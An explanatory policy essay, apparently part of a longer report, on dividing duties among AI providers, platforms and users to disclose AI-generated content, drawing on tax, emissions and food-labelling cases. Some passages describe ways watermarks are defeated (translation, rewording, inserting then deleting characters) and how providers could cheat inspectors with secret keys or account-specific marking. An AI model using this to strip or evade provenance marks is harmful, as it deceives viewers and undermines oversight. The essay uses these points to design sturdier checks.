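With labels this patchy, a viewer learns little from a missing one. If AI made 300 of the 1,000 images in a feed, and the platform labelled a third of those and no genuine ones, 200 of the 900 unlabelled images would come from AI. A careful viewer would therefore lower the estimated chance that an unlabelled image came from AI only from 30 to 22 per cent. If the platform labelled 67 per cent of the AI images, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did, the estimate would fall to about 12 per cent. Most people will probably trust unlabelled images more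 than these figures justify, like the players in the laboratory experiment who guessed too high when a message was blank.

A suspicious viewer can bypass the platform and use the provider's own detector, if there is one. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies whose AI products had enough users to fall under California's law. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's tool recognised all the test images made by its own generator. An authority that ran the same test in the first weeks of the new rules would have failed most of the companies.

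Public access to detection tools is also uneven. Anyone can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's checking tool, and Anthropic offers a similar tool for files. But OpenAI is opening its text detector to researchers first, and in early December 2026 Anthropic's text detector was still limited to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and some business customers. When OpenAI's tool finds no mark in an image, it doesn't report whether OpenAI's systems made the image.

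## Who should carry the duty for AI-generated content

A provider's mark on an image may disappear before anyone sees the image, so a duty on the provider alone will often leave the viewer uninformed. The tax, emissions and food cases can help decide who else should have a duty, because a few questions separate the rules that worked from those that failed.

| Fact | Who knows it | Who gains from silence | Can an outsider check? | Who else knows | What worked |
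|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | The worker | The worker | Yes, against the employer's report | The employer | The employer's separate report, with withholding |
| A sole trader's profit | The trader | The trader | Only through the trader's own books | Customers and card companies, for sales only | In São Paulo, rewards for shoppers who asked for receipts, in part |
| Factory emissions in Gujarat | The plant | The plant, and any auditor it hires | Yes, by measuring again | No one independent | Random assignment of auditors, pooled fees and backchecks |
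| Exhaust from Volkswagen's diesels | The carmaker | The carmaker | Yes, on the road | No one | A test that the car could not recognise |
| Methane leaks | Often no one, until someone measures | The operator | Yes, from the air | No one | Outside measurement found the leaks, but the reports have yet to catch up |
| Fat in packaged food | The maker | Makers of fatty food | Yes, in a laboratory | No one | A compulsory number and laboratory tests |
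| Modified crops behind refined oil | The farmer | Sellers of the oil | Not by testing the oil | Each supplier with records | In the EU, written statements along the chain, though compliance is hard to measure |

Disclosure rules mostly worked where an outsider could cheaply test the fact directly, as with salad dressing labels, or where someone with little to gain from silence had to report it separately, as with wages. Where neither was possible, as with a plumber's cash income, people hid a great deal.

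Someone who uses AI-generated content usually knows that AI made it and often gains from silence, like a plumber paid in cash. A researcher may fear a hostile reviewer, an advertiser may want a product to look real, and a fraudster needs the victim to believe the video. Outsiders can use style to estimate AI use across thousands of papers, but style is too weak as evidence to prove that one author used AI. Unlike the plumber's cash, though, most AI content comes from the computers of a company that knows it made the content. That company could report it, as employers report wages to the tax authority.

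### The provider as employer

An AI provider can mark a text before the user receives it, much as an employer withholds tax before paying a worker. Withholding means the worker doesn't have to choose between reporting income honestly and keeping more of it. A user who doesn't disclose the use of AI still passes on a marked text unless they remove the mark. This comparison is an inference from the tax evidence, not a published position.

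AI systems have far fewer providers than users. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, argue that the market is so concentrated that a few major providers could watermark a significant fraction of all AI content. Enforcement would also take fewer checks. If 20 providers serve 500 million people who each generate ten items a week, checking just one item in 10,000 after publication would take 500,000 checks a week. An authority could instead generate 1,000 items with each provider's system, 20,000 in all, to learn whether the marks work for everyone.

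A large provider would also struggle to cheat in secret, for the reason Kleven, Kreiner and Saez gave for large employers. Many engineers can see whether the marking software is running, and any of them could reveal that the company had switched it off. An auditor can also compare what the company tells the authorities with the billing data and technical records it keeps for its own use.

A provider that marks its AI-generated content helps checkers identify it. Susser and colleagues explain that style detectors look for imperfections that developers are trying to remove, so detection gets harder as models improve. A watermark detector instead looks for a signal that the provider added on purpose.

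Many small developers who might object to the cost of marking build on a larger company's model and inherit its marks. OpenAI tells business customers that they can carry its marks forward "without additional investment". Google has released its text watermark as open-source software, according to InfoQ (2026), and OpenAI plans to do the same, Rijo reports. Compliance costs more for a small company that trains its own model and also has to run a detection service, but a shared detector would remove much of that cost. Exempting small companies from marking would also exempt the obscure apps that people might choose for deception.

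### What the provider does not know

An employer's report is almost enough to work out what a worker owes in tax, because employees have few costs to deduct. A provider's mark on AI-generated text is much less informative. Suppose a nurse writes a complaint to the hospital and asks a chatbot to make it more polite. A colleague asks the chatbot what to complain about, then writes the letter by hand. Only the nurse's letter will carry a mark, although the nurse supplied the ideas in that letter and the chatbot supplied those in the colleague's. The mark has the same limit as the tax form for a sofa sold at a loss, which correctly showed the payment but not whether any tax was due.

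Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, argues that Claude's watermark can flag text that Claude only proofread, while a publisher may post an unlabelled article written entirely by AI. The first point is slightly overstated, because light corrections often leave too little of the mark to detect. The harder cases are rewrites and translations, where the model chose most of the words and the person supplied everything else.

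Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argues in its article *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that a watermark reduces every kind of AI use to a yes or a no, and gives people who dislike all AI a way to accuse those who use it sensibly. Masnick, who uses AI to review articles but not to write them, points to a scheme that rates AI involvement from one to five. A provider could not assign this rating, because it does not see what happens to the text afterwards. The user could, but a user with something to hide would choose the most flattering rating.

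The provider does know whose account made the request, an important fact that current watermarks leave out. Adding it would make the mark much more like a wage report, but also much more dangerous, because it could expose a dissident who used a chatbot to translate a leaflet or a whistleblower who used one to disguise a recognisable style. Susser and colleagues warn that companies could build an account's identity into the watermark of a video, which has plenty of room for it, though text has much less. They even suggest that companies could come to adopt such marks because surveillance makes them profitable.

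A tax office needs the worker's name to send a bill, but a viewer of a flood video mainly needs to know that AI made it. Leaving the creator's name out of the mark weakens deterrence, since nobody can trace an unlabelled deepfake from the mark alone, but investigators with a court order can still ask the provider for its ordinary account records. That seems better than a mark that identifies everybody.

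### Why a provider might leave its output unmarked

An employer has its own reason to report wages, because it deducts them from its taxable profit. An AI provider gets no deduction for marking a text, and its customer may dislike the mark. In this way the provider is like the auditors in Gujarat, who depended for work on the plants they audited and knew what those plants wanted.

In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from internal documents and unnamed insiders, that OpenAI had built a text watermark but had not released it. The tool had been ready for about a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024). One insider said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). Willison (2024) quotes the *Journal* on a survey that OpenAI commissioned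 in April 2023, in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT's users said they would use it less if it had a watermark, according to The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT*.

OpenAI gave different reasons. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), it conceded that its text watermark was highly accurate and survived some paraphrasing. But anyone could defeat it by translating the text, having another AI model reword it, or asking for a special character between the words and then deleting it. The company also feared that a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI because English is not their first language. It had prioritised images and sound because it thought them riskier.

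These reasons were not just a pretext. The watermark that OpenAI uses now is still easy to defeat by rewording, and Susser and colleagues also worry that false accusations could fall unfairly on people learning English. The survey figures are second-hand, and what people say they would do is a poor guide to what they do. But the objections of 2024 still applied in October 2026, when OpenAI began to watermark text for users in the EU and named EU law as the reason. Rijo reports that the watermark is still not the default outside the EU. The law evidently changed OpenAI's decision, whatever its earlier motives were.

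The commercial risk is greatest for a provider that marks alone. Suppose two providers have 10 million customers each, and one customer in ten would switch to avoid a watermark. If only one provider marks its text, it loses a million customers to the other. If both do, neither loses customers, because there is no unmarked provider to switch to. Each does better by not marking, whatever the other does, so a voluntary scheme may never start, even though neither would lose customers under a rule that bound both. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) makes the general point that a provider may bear the whole penalty for marking while others enjoy much of the benefit.

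Anthropic's experience is early evidence of how many customers would switch providers to avoid a watermark. It watermarks text worldwide, which United Nations University notes is a choice and not a legal obligation. Anthropic says it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions* (Shah, 2026) reports that some customers cancelled $100-a-month plans because they feared awkward questions from clients about who had written their code and documents, and that some were moving to services that do not mark text in the same way. Anthropic said it had seen no statistically significant rise in cancellations. That is the company's own account and covers only the first days after the announcement, but it suggests that most of the 30 per cent in OpenAI's survey would not follow through.

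A provider could also obey the rule in public and sell exceptions in private. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) calls this "ghostwriting access". Once marks are standard, unmarked text becomes valuable, and a provider could charge a premium for it. Providers want to recognise their own output to keep it out of the training data for new models, but they could still do this by marking the premium text with a second secret key that the public detector does not check. This would be like a firm keeping false books for the tax office and true ones for itself.

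Susser and colleagues expect businesses that buy AI services to welcome watermarks because they show how much staff use AI, though the staff may not welcome them. They see the worst conflict where people make content with one company's tool and publish it elsewhere, as with homework, research papers and social media posts. Readers then want to know whether AI was used, but the provider has little reason to produce evidence that its tool was involved. Disclosure also matters most to the public in these cases, so relying on goodwill is a poor choice.

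### Models that run at home

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider handles the output, just as no third party reports cash income. After American card companies began reporting sales to the tax authority, traders went on hiding what the new forms did not cover. This suggests that if hosted services mark everything, some people who dislike marks will switch to models they run at home.

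Wage reporting is worth having even though it misses cash, and so are marks on content from the big services. Susser and colleagues think that marked content from major providers would far outweigh the "trace amounts" of unmarked content from self-hosted models. That may be right for volume but not for harm. Suppose that of every 1,000 AI images, 900 come from services that mark them and 100 from self-hosted models, and that 1 per cent of the marked images and 20 per cent of the unmarked ones are meant to deceive. The marks would then cover 90 per cent of the images but only nine of the 29 deceptive ones. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* likewise expects watermarks to help mostly with content from popular models and to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

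This makes false confidence the most serious objection to the provider's duty. Viewers who get used to seeing labels on AI images may trust unlabelled ones more, and those would include most of the deceptive images in the example. Susser and colleagues fear that watermarks will also appeal to policymakers as an easy way to look responsive while putting off harder decisions.

### What only the user can tell

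There is a good case for giving the user some of the duty, because the same picture can be harmless or fraudulent depending on its use. A realistic image of a flooded street could appear on the cover of a novel, in an insurer's brochure or in a false news report. Only the user knows how the picture will be used, how much of the work a person did and whether anyone checked it, and the user decides whether to publish it.

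Journals found that users often fail to disclose AI use when the duty rests on them alone. A mark added by the provider could improve this, because falsely denying AI use becomes risky once someone else holds evidence of it. Danish taxpayers reported their wages honestly for the same reason. In the earlier example of an author deciding whether to admit AI use, disclosure made sense only if the chance of exposure was above 50 per cent. A journal that ran a watermark detector on 60 per cent of its papers, and caught 90 per cent of the marked ones it checked, would raise that chance from close to zero at present to 54 per cent.

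The mark can also help honest users. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggests in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that a watermark could help creators explain how they made a piece, or help businesses check work from suppliers. If a translator declares that a machine produced the first draft, a detector's result can support the statement, and the client learns something from the statement that the mark alone does not show.

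The user's duty should therefore cover only what the user alone knows. A company that publishes an AI picture of its own factory should have to tell readers that the scene is invented. Requiring everyone to declare every sentence that AI corrected would produce many trivial statements and burden people who write in a second language most. Private individuals' fakes can do as much harm as a company's, but hoaxers would ignore a rule requiring millions of people to label their jokes, so it would fall mostly on the careless and the scrupulous.

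### The last party before the viewer

Platforms do not know how a picture was made, but they decide whether viewers learn what the AI provider knew. Many remove the metadata during upload. OpenAI, itself a provider, wrote in its 2026 account of content provenance that "provenance only works if it survives beyond the first platform where content is created". This argument is plainly right, even though OpenAI has duties of its own and an interest in spreading them to other companies.

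In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, technical writer Brittney Ball (2026) uses the term "Machine-Only Transparency" for marks that only machines can read. Ball observes that a provider can fully comply with EU law while a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Shoppers had the same trouble with QR codes on American food, although they at least had a code to scan.

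It is harder to say whether a platform should also look for unmarked AI content, as Chinese law requires. If people upload 10 million genuine photographs a day and the platform's style detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, the platform will put false notices on 100,000 real pictures every day. Reading a provider's signed record produces almost no errors of that kind. A platform that has to guess will also learn to err in whichever direction harms it less. A duty to preserve and show existing marks is easier to obey and much easier to enforce.

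Even accurate labels can mislead. Meta at first labelled pictures as AI-made whenever it found signals of AI use, and people complained that the label also appeared on real photographs they had merely retouched. Susser and colleagues recount that Meta then reversed the policy. If phones use AI to sharpen every photograph, a label for any use of AI will appear on nearly all of them, and viewers will have little reason to notice it. A label stays useful only if it is reserved for content that AI generated or changed in a way that matters, so the provider's record has to distinguish an invented scene from a brightened sky.

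Susser and colleagues would rather move away from labels on single items. They compare watermarks to testing a city's waste water for disease, which shows how much infection there is without identifying anyone. A detector that is unreliable on any one text can still measure the overall share of watermarked texts correctly if its error rates are known. Suppose it catches 60 per cent of watermarked texts, wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others and flags 18.7 per cent of all posts. The watermarked share must then be 30 per cent, because 0.6 × 30 + 0.01 × 70 = 18.7. People also have less reason to remove a watermark that nobody will use against them.

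For example, arXiv stopped accepting unreviewed surveys and position papers in computer science after a surge of AI-written ones. It judged the growth by rough signs, but watermarks could have measured it. Measuring the amount of AI-written text is a persuasive use of watermarks, even though they are weak in text. It doesn't help someone who has to decide tonight whether the flood in a video is real. It also depends on platforms opening their data, and a platform full of AI content may prefer not to publish the figure. A platform that counts its own AI content is self-reporting, so outside researchers would need a random sample of posts to check the result.

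### Proof from the people with nothing to hide

All these duties require information from people who may gain from silence. The opposite approach is to let people with authentic material prove that it is authentic, because they gain from doing so. A newspaper, for example, benefits from showing that a photograph came from its photographer's camera. OpenAI notes that camera makers and news organisations already certify the origin of their own pictures with the same kind of signed records that AI companies attach to images.

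Proof of origin has a large advantage over marks on AI content because it does not need the deceiver's cooperation. Someone who makes a fake at home can easily leave off an AI label, but cannot easily add a newspaper's signature. Signed recordings also make it harder for people caught on video to blame a deepfake. Masnick thinks this excuse, which usually fails, has been the main trouble with deepfakes so far.

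Viewers would have good reason to distrust unsigned material only if nearly all genuine material were signed, though, and Susser and colleagues think this is realistic only in a stable and fairly centralised environment. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images come from AI and none of them is signed. If 60 per cent of the 700 genuine images are also unsigned, because the phone is old or the photographer wanted privacy, the unsigned group holds 420 genuine images and 300 AI ones. An unsigned image is then still more likely to be genuine. If only 10 per cent of the genuine images are unsigned, an unsigned image has an 81 per cent chance of coming from AI.

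During the long period in between, the doubt would fall on honest people with cheap equipment or good reasons to stay anonymous. A witness filming police violence, for example, may not want a record of the device and the time. A signature also shows only that a certain camera took a picture, not that the scene was real, since someone could photograph a screen. For written text, an author can sign an essay, but the signature does not show who chose the words. Proof of origin is worth encouraging for news photographs and recordings, but it is a poor basis for a general duty.

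### Dividing the duty

The evidence points to a divided duty, in which the provider marks the content, the platform preserves and shows the mark, and the user is responsible for the context in which the content is used. This too is an inference from the earlier cases. Chinese law already assigns duties to all three, and European law assigns them to the provider and the professional user, but assigning duties without checks would repeat the mistake of Gujarat's old audit system.

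Inspectors should test providers without notice. They can easily buy access to an AI system, and should use ordinary accounts, because a provider that knew the inspectors' accounts could mark content only for them, just as Volkswagen's software ran full emissions controls only during laboratory tests. The tests can be small. If a provider leaves the mark off one image in 20, a random sample of 60 will include at least one unmarked image 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors should also test the expensive plans and the services that reach customers through other companies, since anyone selling access to unmarked output would hide it there.

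The authority should appoint auditors, on the terms that worked in Gujarat, to check facts that outsiders cannot test, such as whether a second key exists.

The authority also needs a detector that does not depend on the provider's word. ArentFox Schiff observes that only the company with the secret key can test for its text watermark. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who proposed an early text watermark and once worked at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the EU's law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools.

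Providers have a reason besides self-protection to be cautious about releasing detectors. Susser and colleagues describe a dilemma in which each wider release of a detector teaches more people how to evade it, and anyone who obtains the key could forge the mark on a human text. An independent body that held every provider's key and answered queries would avoid the need to distribute the keys. It would also let a reader test a text once, without guessing which company's model wrote it, but it would be an attractive target for thieves.

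Platforms should be tested as Indicator has already tested them, by posting files marked as AI-generated and counting how many get labeled. Any researcher can repeat this test, and a regulator could publish each platform's score every few months. The law should also govern the wording platforms use. A platform that finds no mark should not describe a picture as genuine, and a notice should distinguish generated scenes from edited ones.

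**The user** is the hardest party to check, so the duty should be narrow enough for a regulator to enforce. It suits organisations and people who publish for a living, because they have something to lose and can keep records. A publisher that omits a label because an editor reviewed the text should have to record who reviewed it and what they changed. The publisher writes this record itself, so it proves little alone, but a freelance author's emails or a provider's mark may contradict it. The penalty should be larger for a false statement than for an omission and, following Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, much smaller for a publisher that corrects a missing label before anyone complains.

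A watermark alone should never settle a case. An editor or teacher who finds one still has to ask the writer how they used the model. If the writer has already disclosed using it for translation, the question is settled. If the writer denied any use of AI, the editor has a reason to ask for drafts. The watermark serves as a separate report to check against the writer's own account, just as a tax office compares a wage report with what the person declared.

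These measures do not work against someone who generates a video of a flood on a home computer, strips any marks from it and posts it under a false name. No provider handles the video, the platform finds no mark to display, and the person will not volunteer a label. Investigators would have to rely on the laws against fraud and defamation, and viewers would have to rely on news organisations that sign their own footage of the same street.
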